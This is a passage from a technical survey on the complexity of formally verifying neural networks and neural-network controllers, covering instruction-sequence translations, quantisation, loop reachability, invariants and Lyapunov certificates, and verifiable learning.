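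Allowing a small tolerance δ avoids this problem. In Bournez and colleagues' version, the checker must answer yes if some input brings the output within δ of the bad region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. A limited number of digits is then enough, and the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. This holds even at width 6 for sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth functions, because a network with two extra neurons per layer can closely approximate the width-4 ReLU network. A no answer guarantees that the output stays more than δ away from the bad region, but a yes may be a false alarm, in which the output comes within 2δ of the region without entering it.

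## Translating a network into an instruction sequence

Computers store a neural network's numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on a chip is a program that turns input bits into output bits. An engineer can therefore rewrite it as an instruction sequence and ask whether the fast checks for those programs apply. Neither Bergstra and Middelburg nor the papers on network verification discussed above make this connection, but the translation takes only a few standard steps.

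### From network to circuit to program

A *fixed-precision network*, also called a quantised network, adds, multiplies, rounds and compares b-bit numbers. Each of these operations has a standard logic circuit. Adding two numbers takes a number of gates proportional to b, and long multiplication takes a number proportional to b². A circuit for the whole network is therefore at most polynomially larger than the network.

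Bergstra and Middelburg (2008), in *Instruction Sequences and Non-uniform Complexity Theory*, show how to turn any circuit of NOT, OR and AND gates into an instruction sequence. Every gate gets its own auxiliary register, which starts at 0. The program sets this register to 1 if the gate's output is 1:

| Gate | Instructions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a | +a, jump 2, set aux to 1 | 3 |
| a OR b | +a, jump 2, +b, set aux to 1 | 4 |
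| a AND b | +a, jump 2, jump 3, +b, set aux to 1 | 5 |

In the AND block, if a is 0, execution skips "jump 2" and reaches "jump 3", which leads past the end of the block, so aux stays at 0. If a is 1, "jump 2" leads to the test of b, which determines whether aux becomes 1. After the last gate, three more instructions copy the result to the output register and stop execution.

The program's length is proportional to the number of gates, but it is rarely close to the minimum. For example, the parity of two bits is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". These four gates give a program of 20 instructions, whereas the parity program without auxiliary registers has eight.

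A network outputs a number, but the correctness problem concerns programs that output one bit. We can add comparisons that test whether the input lies in the given region and the output lies in the bad region, so that the program outputs 1 exactly on the counterexamples. The network is safe if and only if this program computes the constant function 0, so a reachability query on a fixed-precision network is an instance of the correctness problem.

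### A small network in numbers

A network with two 8-bit inputs, four hidden units and one output has eight weights in the first layer and four in the second, so one pass takes 12 multiplications.

*Instruction Sequences Expressing Multiplication Algorithms* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2013) gives exact lengths for arithmetic programs. Adding two n-bit numbers takes 21n + 1 instructions, and multiplying them takes 36n² + 24n + 1. Karatsuba's multiplication method gives a shorter program only above 256 bits. An 8-bit multiplication therefore takes 2,497 instructions, and twelve of them take 29,964. Adding up the products and the constants takes 12 additions of 16-bit numbers, at 337 instructions each, which brings the total to about 34,000. The ReLU operations add little, since each one only has to set a result to zero if its sign bit is 1.

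The program can be shorter because the weights never change. Multiplying by a weight with four 1s in binary means adding four shifted copies of the input, which takes three additions. The shifts need no extra instructions, since the program can read different registers instead. If four 1s are typical, the whole network takes about 16,000 instructions.

The shortest non-zeroness test on 16 bits has 25 instructions, but it computes a different function from the translated network, so the difference in length doesn't show that the translation is longer than necessary. The limits for arbitrary functions are more informative. The one-input-at-a-time construction needs at most 262,142 instructions for any function from 16 bits to one bit, and Bergstra and Middelburg's counting argument shows that some of these functions need more than 4,096.

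Running the 34,000-instruction program on all 65,536 inputs takes about 2.2 billion steps, or roughly two seconds at a billion steps per second. Five 8-bit inputs have 1.1 × 10^12 possible combinations, and trying them all takes 13 days even at a million runs per second.

### Why hardness carries over

Translating networks into instruction sequences shows that checking networks is at most a polynomial factor harder than checking instruction sequences. To show that checking networks is hard, we need a translation into networks instead, which the previous section gives for 3-SAT formulas.

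These networks need very little precision. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer point out in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that the networks' only constants are 0, ½ and 1, which every reasonable number format can represent exactly. In their version, the unit that checks whether all n clauses are true adds up n values, so the format needs enough bits to count to n.

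A tree of units that each combine two values, ReLU(a + b − 1), removes even that requirement, because it does the same job without large sums. If the inputs are whole numbers, the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 allows only 0 and 1, so the network needs no extra units to exclude ½. All the numbers then lie between −4 and 3 and fit in three bits. Checking is therefore NP-hard even for networks with three-bit arithmetic, as long as the number of inputs can grow. The hardness result for narrow networks, by contrast, depends on very long numbers.

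Bergstra and Middelburg's hardness proof also has a direct counterpart for networks. For inputs that are 0 or 1 and have the sum s, a single ReLU unit computes the non-zeroness test:

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

Let g be the output of a network that returns 1 if the inputs satisfy a certain formula and 0 otherwise. Subtracting g from the expression above makes the answer wrong on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Checking whether a network computes the non-zeroness test is therefore co-NP-complete, as it is for unrestricted instruction sequences.

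Wurm gives a similar argument for *network equivalence*, the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function. The network for g is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking a network can therefore be hard even when the specification is complete and as simple as "always output 0".

### Fixed precision and the complexity classes

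Alsmann and colleagues prove that the reachability query is NP-complete for a network whose weights are already in a fixed-precision format, just as it is for exact arithmetic. Membership in NP is easier to show than for exact arithmetic because a suitable input has a fixed number of bits, so the input can serve as a short proof of a yes answer without guessing an on/off pattern.

They conclude that exact tools for quantised networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over those for real-valued networks. That is reasonable if "overhead" refers to the complexity class. But fixed precision removes one shortcut, which none of these papers discusses.

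With exact arithmetic, a query with k unstable neurons takes at most 2^k linear programs, so a query with none takes one. This bound fails when the network rounds its results. Suppose a unit adds two bits a and b, halves the sum and rounds down. The result is 1 exactly when both bits are 1, so the unit computes "a and b". A unit that computes 1 − a supplies "not". These sums are never negative, so every ReLU unit is stable, but such units can evaluate any Boolean formula. Exact checking with rounding is therefore NP-hard even with no unstable neurons, so it cannot be fixed-parameter tractable in k unless P = NP.

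*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that in fixed-point arithmetic, the graph of a ReLU unit is a staircase with exponentially many flat steps, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. A checker can still use linear programs if it allows a margin large enough to cover all the rounding, but then its answers are not always exact.

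### Where the PSPACE result comes from

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard. They present this as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and as part of the reason tools for quantised networks lag behind. The result depends on two features of their problem.

One feature is the specification language. A *bit-vector formula* can apply "and", "or" and "not" to two numbers bit by bit and compare the results. For example, it can require the last bit of the output to be 0, which linear inequalities cannot do. The other feature is that the bit width is a separate part of the input, written in binary, so 41 binary digits can specify a width of 2^40 (about a trillion) bits.

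The proof uses these long numbers as truth tables. It starts from a formula with quantifiers, such as "for every u there is a v such that u and v differ". The numbers for u and v each have two bits, one for the case u = 0 and one for the case u = 1. The network outputs the constant 01 for u and takes the two bits for v from its input. The specification requires the two numbers to differ in every bit. The input 10 satisfies it, so the formula is true.

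If the formula is "there is a v such that for every u, u and v differ", v must not depend on u. The network then allows only 00 and 11 for v. Each of these agrees with 01 in one bit, so the formula is false.

A formula with k "for every" variables has 2^k cases, so each number has 2^k bits. The specification is still as short as the formula, because one bitwise operation handles all the cases at once. Deciding whether such quantified formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

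Alsmann and colleagues separated the two features:

| How the network is given | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the fixed-precision format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point format with the width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
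| Exact weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

The paper's introduction attributes the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language rather than to quantisation, but the table suggests that the increase requires both. With bit-vector formulas, the problem stays in NP as long as the weights are written out in the format, because the length of the network's description then limits the length of the input.

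The proof of the entries for linear inequalities and exact weights assumes that rounding the weights to the given format takes polynomial time. This assumption fails if the width is exponential and the rounded digits have to be written out. For example, the weight 1/3 has an endless binary expansion, so at a width of 2^40 bits its rounded form has about a trillion digits. The assumption holds for the formats that engineers use.

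To prove the PSPACE upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues replace the network with a machine that reads all the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting with the least significant. At each position the machine needs to store only the carries, some information about rounding, the guessed on/off pattern and its current position. This takes polynomial memory, even if the numbers are exponentially long.

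Floating-point numbers make this harder because the machine has to align two numbers with different exponents before it can add them. If the exponents differ by a million, it has to store a million bits. A constant exponent width limits the shift, which keeps the problem in PSPACE. In the general case, the best known method is to guess an exponentially long input and check it, which gives the NEXP bound. It is not known whether the problem is that hard.

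None of this makes an 8-bit network PSPACE-hard to check, because a formula with 20 variables preceded by "for every" already requires numbers of about a million bits. Henzinger and colleagues also note that their specification language can express more than the combinations of linear inequalities that are most common in practice. The staircase produced by rounding is a more plausible explanation for the slower tools, since it occurs at every bit width.

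### The tractable conditions, one by one

Bergstra and Middelburg's fast checks work only when the program's form and function meet certain conditions. A trained network meets some of these conditions and can be made to meet others, but not in the combination that the checks require.

A single pass goes through the layers in order, so the translated program needs only forward jumps and meets the no-loops condition. Having no loops places the checking problem in co-NP but does not make checking fast, since the instruction sequences that are hard to check have no loops either.

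**Length near the minimum.** Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a typical trained network. Even for addition, Bergstra and Middelburg describe their program only as "at present the shortest ones that we could devise". For the small network above, if the program with constant weights has about 16,000 instructions, the general version has an excess length of at least 18,000, which makes a bound such as 2^(6m) useless.

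Finding the minimum is likely to be harder than checking. Wurm places the corresponding problem for networks, network minimisation, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level of Σ₂ᴾ, which is one above NP and co-NP. It is placed there because finding a smaller network also requires checking that it computes the same function, and that check is itself co-NP-complete.

**Each input read once.** Every unit in the first layer of an ordinary network reads every input, so a direct translation of the small network reads each input bit at least four times, once for each hidden unit.

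A program can get around the read-once restriction by copying its inputs. It copies each of the 16 input bits into an auxiliary register with two instructions, a test and "set aux to 1", and then reads only the copies. The program is now read-once, but it is no easier to check, because it reads the copies repeatedly instead. The same method works for every hard program in Bergstra and Middelburg's proof, so reading each input once helps only if the program has no other storage.

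The arithmetic programs above break the rule that programs may only read and jump, since they store carries and partial sums. But storage is not necessary, because the translation of formulas described earlier produces short programs without auxiliary registers. Adding "set out to 1" and a stop makes these programs good instruction sequences.

Networks with a fixed number of layers have formulas of polynomial length for each output bit. Well-known circuits can add and multiply with a longest chain of gates that grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits. Writing out each shared gate again wherever it is used turns such a circuit into a formula of polynomial length. The polynomial's exponent grows with the number of layers, and the formula reads the same inputs many times.

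For arbitrary circuits, Bergstra and Middelburg did not know whether a ban on auxiliary registers could force programs to grow faster than any polynomial.

A program for a network can avoid repeated reads or avoid storage, but generally not both. For example, the last bit of the sum of two whole numbers is the parity of their last bits, a and b. Suppose a program without storage tests each of these bits in only one instruction, a first. The answer depends on b whatever the value of a, so both outcomes of the first test must lead to the same test of b. After that, the program has no record of a, so its answer cannot depend on a, although the parity does.

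A checker can look up the shortest programs for a function only if that function is fully specified. A controller usually has no list of right outputs, only a safety property, such as a limit on the braking command, and many different networks satisfy the same property.

Adding the comparisons described earlier gives a fully specified function, since the combined program is correct exactly when it always outputs 0. But the shortest program for that function is a single stop instruction, so the small network's program has an excess length of tens of thousands of instructions. For a network, the simple check for this function amounts to trying every input.

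One condition that does carry over is that the inputs have few bits in total, which doesn't depend on the form of the program. A checker can then try every input, however many units the network has. For any fixed number of input bits, this takes time proportional to the size of the network.

### Whether pruning helps

*Pruning* removes weights from a trained network, usually those that contribute least to its output. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole units or similar blocks. Pruning makes the network smaller and sparser, so it might seem to restore some of the missing conditions.

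Pruning shortens the translated program. In the small network, each pruned weight saves about 2,500 instructions with general multiplication, or about 1,000 if the program takes advantage of the weights being fixed. But pruning generally changes the function too, and the shortest program for the new function is also unknown, so the shorter program may be no closer to its minimum length.

Pruning would have to remove at least six of the eight first-layer weights to make each input feed only one unit. If the two remaining weights lead to different units, the output is a function of one input plus a function of the other. If they lead to the same unit, the output bends along only one straight line in the plane of the two inputs. Either way, the network can represent far fewer functions than before.

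A network like this is easy to check if every unit also feeds only one other unit and the inputs vary independently. With 8-bit results, a checker can list each unit's possible values, at most 256, and work forward to the output. The translated program still would not be a read-once good sequence, because even adding two numbers produces a parity.

Pruning is more likely to reduce the number of unstable neurons. A neuron with fewer incoming weights generally has a narrower range, so it is more likely to be always on or always off. That helps a verifier that uses exact arithmetic, although pruning is not guaranteed to help with any particular network.

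The available evidence concerns the search for counterexamples. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) compared two ways of finding *adversarial inputs*, slightly altered inputs that change a network's answer. One method searched the original network directly, and the other used a pruned copy. The networks classified images from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

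Searching by way of the pruned copy was faster than searching the original network directly for most instances at every pruning rate, with or without *finetuning* (further training to recover lost accuracy). Finetuning did not help at low pruning rates. It could help at high ones, but direct search was generally faster once the time spent finetuning was included. That time would have to be spread over several queries about the same network for finetuning to be worthwhile.

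These results do not extend to proofs of safety. An engineer who finds a suspicious input for a pruned copy can run the original network on it to check whether its answer also changes. But even if the pruned copy has no bad inputs, the original may have some, because the two networks compute different functions.

An engineer who deploys the pruned network itself needs a proof about that network. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes incremental verification for compressed networks, guided by *minimal unsatisfiable cores*. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of conditions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. The conditions in a core are enough to rule out a counterexample, so the core is a natural candidate for reuse after a small change to the network.

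### Hard classes and single networks

Bergstra and Middelburg's conditions are sufficient for a fast check, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The small network with two 8-bit inputs does not meet most of them, but a computer can still check it completely in about two seconds.

NP-completeness applies to an unlimited collection of networks and queries, not to one network with one query, which has a yes-or-no answer that some method may find quickly.

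The hard cases are not confined to a few exact settings of the weights, however. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian, who studied networks after adding a small random error to every weight and constant. No verifier that always gives the right answer can have a polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. But the theorem allows an opponent to choose the network before the random error is added, so we cannot infer from it how often training produces a hard case.

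Difficulty can vary greatly from query to query, even for the same network. Henzinger and colleagues tested an image classifier with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic. They checked whether changing each pixel of a given image by up to a set amount could alter the classification. With a limit of one brightness step, their method settled all 99 queries that they counted. With a limit of four steps, it settled 54, or 56 percent. The strongest earlier method they tested settled 92 queries at one step and one query at four.

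Most of the improvement came from calculating the range of each ReLU unit in advance and removing cases that could never occur. With all techniques enabled, the method settled 318 queries across the four limits, compared with only 88 without this simplification. The network and the complexity class were the same in both runs.

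## Controllers that run in a loop

A controller runs its network repeatedly, and the state of the plant carries information from each round to the next. The closed loop is therefore a program inside a "repeat forever" statement. A loop with enough memory can carry out any computation, so repetition brings back the difficulty that instruction sequences avoid by only jumping forward.

### A network that runs a program

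Schilling and Zimmermann built networks that carry out one step of a *two-counter machine* in each pass. This is a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 up. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is 0, or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. The last instruction stops the machine. With a suitable encoding, two-counter machines can compute anything that other computers can, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it ever stops.

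Here is a small program with counters c and d:

- Line 0: add 1 to c
- Line 1: if c = 0, jump to line 3
- Line 2: if d = 0, jump to line 0
- Line 3: stop

The network's three inputs are the line number p and the two counters. The following network is a simplified version of Schilling and Zimmermann's construction. It first finds out which line the machine is on. For example,

a₁ = max(0, 1 − max(0, p − 1) − max(0, 1 − p))

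is 1 if p is 1, and 0 if p is any other whole number. The values a₀ and a₂ do the same for lines 0 and 2. The rest of the network is:

- z₁ = max(0, a₁ − c), which is 1 only on line 1 with c = 0
- z₂ = max(0, a₂ − d), which is 1 only on line 2 with d = 0
- new p = p + a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + z₁ − 3z₂
- new c = c + a₀
- new d = d

The plant returns these three numbers as the next state. From (0, 0, 0), the loop goes to (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), and so on. The first counter keeps growing and p never reaches 3. That is easy to see here, but a method that could decide whether p ever reaches 3 for every such network would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, so reachability in an unlimited number of rounds is undecidable.

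Researchers already knew that some complicated plants make reachability undecidable even without a controller. Here the plant does nothing, so the undecidability must come from the network. The proof needs only one initial state and whole-number weights, so the result doesn't depend on uncertainty about the initial state or on fractional weights. The general construction has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, which get wider as the program gets longer.

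A single hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs may also grow. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six hidden layers and the output layer side by side as seven tracks, and in each round every track passes its result to the next. Seven rounds then compute what the original network computes in one. The network also passes a single 1 around a ring of seven extra numbers, and a state counts as bad only when the 1 is in the right place, so that unfinished results are ignored.

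### Only unsafe loops are sure to give themselves away

If a loop with one known initial state can reach a bad state, running it long enough will show this. But a region of initial states gives infinitely many runs to try. Schilling and Zimmermann handle all these runs at once with *finite automata*, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The symbols here are the binary digits of the loop's initial and final states, and the automaton for k rounds accepts a pair of states exactly when k rounds lead from the first to the second. An algorithm can build these automata for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and test each for a run that ends in the bad region.

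This search eventually detects any unsafe loop but never finishes on a safe one, so the problem is *semi-decidable*. The method requires a plant that an automaton can also describe. Plants that switch between several linear modes qualify, and such models can represent adaptive cruise control.

So no format for safety proofs that an algorithm can check covers every safe loop of this kind. Otherwise, a program could alternate between searching for a bad run and searching for a proof. One of the two searches would always succeed, and the problem would be decidable.

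### A limit on the number of rounds

An engineer who needs safety for only T rounds avoids undecidability. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues studied this case for networks with four neurons per layer, whose state is four numbers between 0 and 1. The next state is again just the network's output. The complexity depends on the horizon and on how the question states it:

| Horizon | Can some initial state lead to a bad one in time? |
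|---|---|
| T rounds, with T in unary | NP-complete |
| T rounds, with T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

In the hardness proofs, the network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape. The network stores each half of the tape as a number in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A continuous function can distinguish these digits because there is a gap between them, as in the single-pass result for narrow networks.

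The first number holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, starting with the nearest cell. The second holds the machine's internal state, followed by the tape from the head rightwards. The third holds intermediate results.

Suppose the left half begins 0.31 in base 4, which is 13/16, and the right half begins 0.13, which is 7/16. (This leaves out the internal state and the rest of the tape.) The head reads the digit 1, replaces it with a 3 and moves one cell to the right. The network then computes:

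- new left half = 3/4 + (13/16)/4 = 61/64, or 0.331 in base 4
- new right half = 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, or 0.3 in base 4

The fourth number deals with invalid inputs, which could produce false solutions here just as in the single-pass proof.

Before each step, the network therefore computes an error that is 0 if the digits it is about to read are valid and positive if they are not. The fourth number is the largest error so far, so it never falls, and a state counts as bad only if this number is still 0. For example, 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4, which is a valid encoding of a tape full of zeros. But 1/8 is 0.02, which begins with an invalid digit, so the error is ½ and the fourth number stays at ½ or more from then on.

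The network checks each digit only when the head reaches it, so the same network works for tapes of any length. The earlier single-pass construction needed a network with one checking piece for every digit.

#### Why the notation matters

Written in unary, as a row of strokes, a horizon T of one million takes a million symbols. In binary it takes 20 digits. Running the loop takes the same work either way, but complexity classes measure that work against the length of the input. To confirm that a given initial state leads to a bad one, a checker runs up to T rounds, which is polynomial in the length of the input if T is in unary and exponential if T is in binary.

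The initial state can also be very long, because T steps of the Turing machine may read T cells of the tape. This is why the binary version is complete for NEXP, where a proof may be exponentially long. If the initial state is fixed, nothing has to be guessed, and running the loop answers the question in exponential time.

The binary version is NEXP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. But this matters mainly when the horizon is too long for anyone to run the loop to the end, and many real horizons are short.

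*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studied a collision-avoidance controller for drones made of 45 networks. Once per second, one of the networks chooses one of five turn commands. The previous command and the time until the drone and another aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. An encounter begins when the other aircraft comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. Clavière and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for an encounter, which is only about 20 rounds of the loop.

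### Unrolling the loop

In the braking example from the first section, chaining the rounds into one network takes only one extra neuron per round. The new speed is

x′ = x − ½h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2).

Speeds are never negative, so a third neuron, max(0, x), can carry the old speed forward. One round is then one hidden layer with three neurons, and T rounds are T such layers. In general, the unrolled network is T times as deep as the network for one round and no wider. Its size is proportional to T, so if T is written in unary, the problem is no harder than a single-pass query. If T is written in binary, the unrolled network can be exponentially larger than the question.

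The last layer gives only the state after T rounds, but a bad state may occur earlier. To catch it, the network can carry one more number m, the highest speed so far, and update it to m + max(0, x′ − m) each round.

Twenty rounds of the braking example have 60 neurons. The 20 that carry the speed are always on, so at most 40 can be unstable. If the initial speed is between 0 and 5, the speed is at most 3.5 after one round, 2 after two and 0.5 after three. From then on, h₁ and h₂ are always off, and only five neurons are unstable in total, however long the horizon is.

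A checker can establish this only if its bounds are tight. If it treats the three neurons as independent, it computes a speed between −4.5 and 8 after one round and between −7.5 and 14 after two, so the computed range grows even though the true range shrinks. According to *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), this build-up of errors is why methods that follow the loop round by round cannot give guarantees for an unlimited time.

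Unrolling the loop into a ReLU network also requires a piecewise-linear plant. For plants with curved behaviour, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) instead turns a sigmoid network into extra stages of the plant's equations and analyses everything as one physical system. This works because the sigmoid function solves a simple differential equation.

### Loops with finitely many states

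As the first section explained, fixed precision makes the unbounded question decidable, because d numbers with b bits each allow at most 2^(db) states.

A checker can take the initial states one at a time and run the loop for 2^(db) rounds from each. By then the loop has started to repeat, so if no bad state has appeared, none ever will. The checker stores the initial state, the current state and the number of rounds, which take about db bits each, plus the working memory to compute one round. The unbounded question is therefore in PSPACE, provided that the model of the plant also rounds its results and takes only polynomial memory to compute.

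With more memory, the check can be much faster. Two 16-bit numbers have about 4.3 billion possible states, so the checker can record which ones it has visited using one bit per state, or about half a gigabyte. It then visits each state at most once, which takes at most about 72 minutes at a million rounds per second. Without this record, the check could take 2^64 rounds, or more than half a million years at the same speed.

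The problem is also PSPACE-hard. ReLU units can act as logic gates, so one pass through the network can carry out one step of any machine with n bits of memory. Deciding whether such a machine ever enters an error state is the PSPACE-complete problem described in the first section. This argument needs n state variables, but each can have very low precision.

With higher precision, two state variables are enough. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves that reachability is PSPACE-complete from dimension 2 upwards for continuous piecewise-linear functions when each coordinate is rounded down to a multiple of 2^−n after every step. The hardness proof stores the two halves of a tape in two numbers, as above, but the machine uses no more tape than its input occupies, so a large enough n ensures that rounding never changes a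 valid state. The theorem is not stated for networks, but a ReLU network can compute any such function exactly if only the state is rounded.

Their proof that the problem is in PSPACE has a flaw, which the simulation above avoids. The proof divides the space into small cells and links one cell to another if *any* point of the first can move into the second. But the rounded system always starts from a corner of a cell, so some of these links are moves it never makes.

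The links can, however, help prove that the unrounded system is safe. The speed of a real vehicle is not a 16-bit number, so a proof about a rounded plant may not apply to the vehicle. The linked cells cover every move of the unrounded system, so if no chain of links leads from an initial cell to a bad one, the unrounded loop is safe as well.

Alsmann and colleagues proved that the query is only NP-complete for a fixed-precision network that runs once, so the loop raises the complexity to PSPACE. But fixed precision makes long horizons easier to check. The checker can count to T in binary, so the question that was NEXP-complete with exact numbers is in PSPACE with fixed precision.

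### Proving one step instead of all of them

Most proofs for an unlimited time avoid following the loop at all. They rely on an *invariant*, a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no bad state.
- From any state in the set, one round leads to another state in the set.

By induction, the loop's state then never leaves the set. Each condition involves at most one round, so a single-pass verifier can check them if the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is made of linear pieces.

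Suppose the vehicle in the braking example starts at a speed between 0 and 5, and it must never go backwards or faster than 5. The set of speeds from 0 to 5 is an invariant:

| Speed x | Next speed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 5 | x − 1.5, which is between 0.5 and 3.5 |

All the next speeds are between 0 and 5, so the vehicle stays within its limits forever.

A *barrier certificate* describes the invariant with a function B that is at most 0 inside the set and positive at every bad state. Here, B(x) = x − 5 covers the upper limit. A *Lyapunov function* proves that the system settles. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls in every round. In the braking example, the target is every speed up to 0.5, and V(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) is a suitable function. The table shows that V falls by 1.5 in each round, or to 0 if less than 1.5 is left. A vehicle with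 a speed of 1,000 therefore reaches the target within 667 rounds. Proving this by unrolling would require 667 copies of the network, while the proof with the Lyapunov function requires one.

#### Why certificates are hard to find

A property can be true without being an invariant. Suppose the vehicle starts at a speed between 4 and 5, and speeds between 0.6 and 0.9 cause harmful vibrations. The vehicle never reaches those speeds, because its speed falls to between 2.5 and 3.5, then to between 1 and 2, and then to 0.5. But the set of all harmless speeds from 0 to 5 is not an invariant, since 2.2 is harmless but would lead to 0.7, which is harmful.

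A checker can repair this by removing every speed that leads to the vibrations, from 2.1 to 2.4. It then has to remove the speeds that lead into that range, from 3.6 to 3.9. The remaining speeds form an invariant that contains all the initial speeds. With one state variable and a simple network, the repair takes two rounds and leaves two extra gaps. With more variables, the gaps can become numerous and irregular, and the process may never end. Because the unbounded problem is undecidable, no method can find a certificate for every safe loop.

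In practice, researchers choose a form for the certificate V in advance and fit it to the system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes the field's move from polynomials to neural networks as barrier functions. In one common method, a solver looks for states where the trained certificate fails, and these states are added to the training data. The check is larger than a query about the controller alone because it compares V(x) with V at the next state, so it involves two copies of V as well as the controller and the plant.

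*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) identifies verification as the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. Simple interval bounds are often uninformative over large regions, and exact solvers do not scale well. Using a network that makes the Lyapunov function V positive by design reduces the work, because positivity no longer has to be verified. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this, and then enlarges the certified region without retraining.

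#### An antibiotic controller

In *Vancomycert*, a person found the invariant. The network chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours based on five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight). It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. The concentration must never exceed a limit above which the drug can damage the kidneys.

After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Sirman and colleagues therefore require that

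current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ limit

for every concentration up to the limit and every patient in a given range, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. For a patient with known drug absorption and elimination rates, this is a linear condition on one pass through the network, and the verifier Marabou can check it. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq then shows by induction that the limit holds after any number of doses. The induction requires each dose to reach its peak before the next one, so that everything given earlier is already declining.

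The formal model adds up only the controller's doses, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover this drug if the model included it as a declining amount. Near the limit, the network must give a dose below a tiny threshold, and any dose that small is treated as zero in the proof. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and they note that not every system has a suitable linear condition.

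#### Learned certificates

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a learned controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region of states. Close to the target, V and its rate of change approach 0, which makes the conditions hard for a numerical solver to check. The proof therefore uses the *eigenvalues* of the linearised system in that area, which determine how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. The largest real part was −7.4789, so even the slowest disturbance in the linearised system shrinks by a factor of more than 1,700 per unit of time.

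*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate verification step. Its training method uses whole sets of states instead of sample points, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges. The experiments covered three benchmark systems and averaged the results over ten random starting points for training. The certificates were small networks, with ten neurons in a single linear layer, eight hidden neurons, or five hidden neurons in a deeper network. The shallowest network could not express certificates for the more complex systems. Training may also fail to converge, in which case the system is proved neither safe nor unsafe.

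General network verifiers can check Lyapunov conditions too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark with a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This turns the whole check into a query about ReLU networks, but the proof applies only to the imitation. Extending it to the drone would need a separate bound on the imitation's errors.

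### Loops that shrink differences

The simulated Turing machine depends on expansion. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, which moves its smaller digits into the leading places. This also multiplies any error by 4, so an initial error of 10^−12 grows to about 1 after 20 shifts.

A loop that never moves two states further apart cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability for such loops avoids the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it. The braking example is such a loop, because the difference between two vehicles' speeds either stays the same or shrinks in each round.

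The case is clearer if every round shrinks all distances between states by at least a fixed factor. The loop then has a single resting point, and all runs approach it. Suppose each round leaves at most 90 percent of any distance, and every initial state is within 10 units of the resting point. After 66 rounds, every run is within 0.01 of that point and stays there. If the bad region is further away than that, showing that no run enters it in the first 66 rounds proves that none ever will. If the resting point lies inside the bad region, away from its edge, every run eventually becomes unsafe. The argument is inconclusive when the point lies exactly on the edge, and it does not apply to loops that merely keep distances from growing.

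Even strong contraction does not make checking easy in the worst case. Any ReLU network becomes contracting if its outputs are multiplied by a small enough constant. If the bad region shrinks by the same factor, checking a single round gives the same answer as before, so it is still NP-hard.

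## Controllers built to be easy to check

An engineer can make a controller easy to check by training only models from a class that can be checked quickly. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, named this approach *verifiable learning*. The classes in this section can learn useful functions from data, whereas read-once programs, which are also easy to check, cannot even add two numbers.

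### Lattice networks

A *two-level lattice network* computes several linear functions of its inputs and sorts them into groups, which may overlap. It takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minima. The braking network from the first section can be written this way:

y = max(0, min(2x − 1, 3)).

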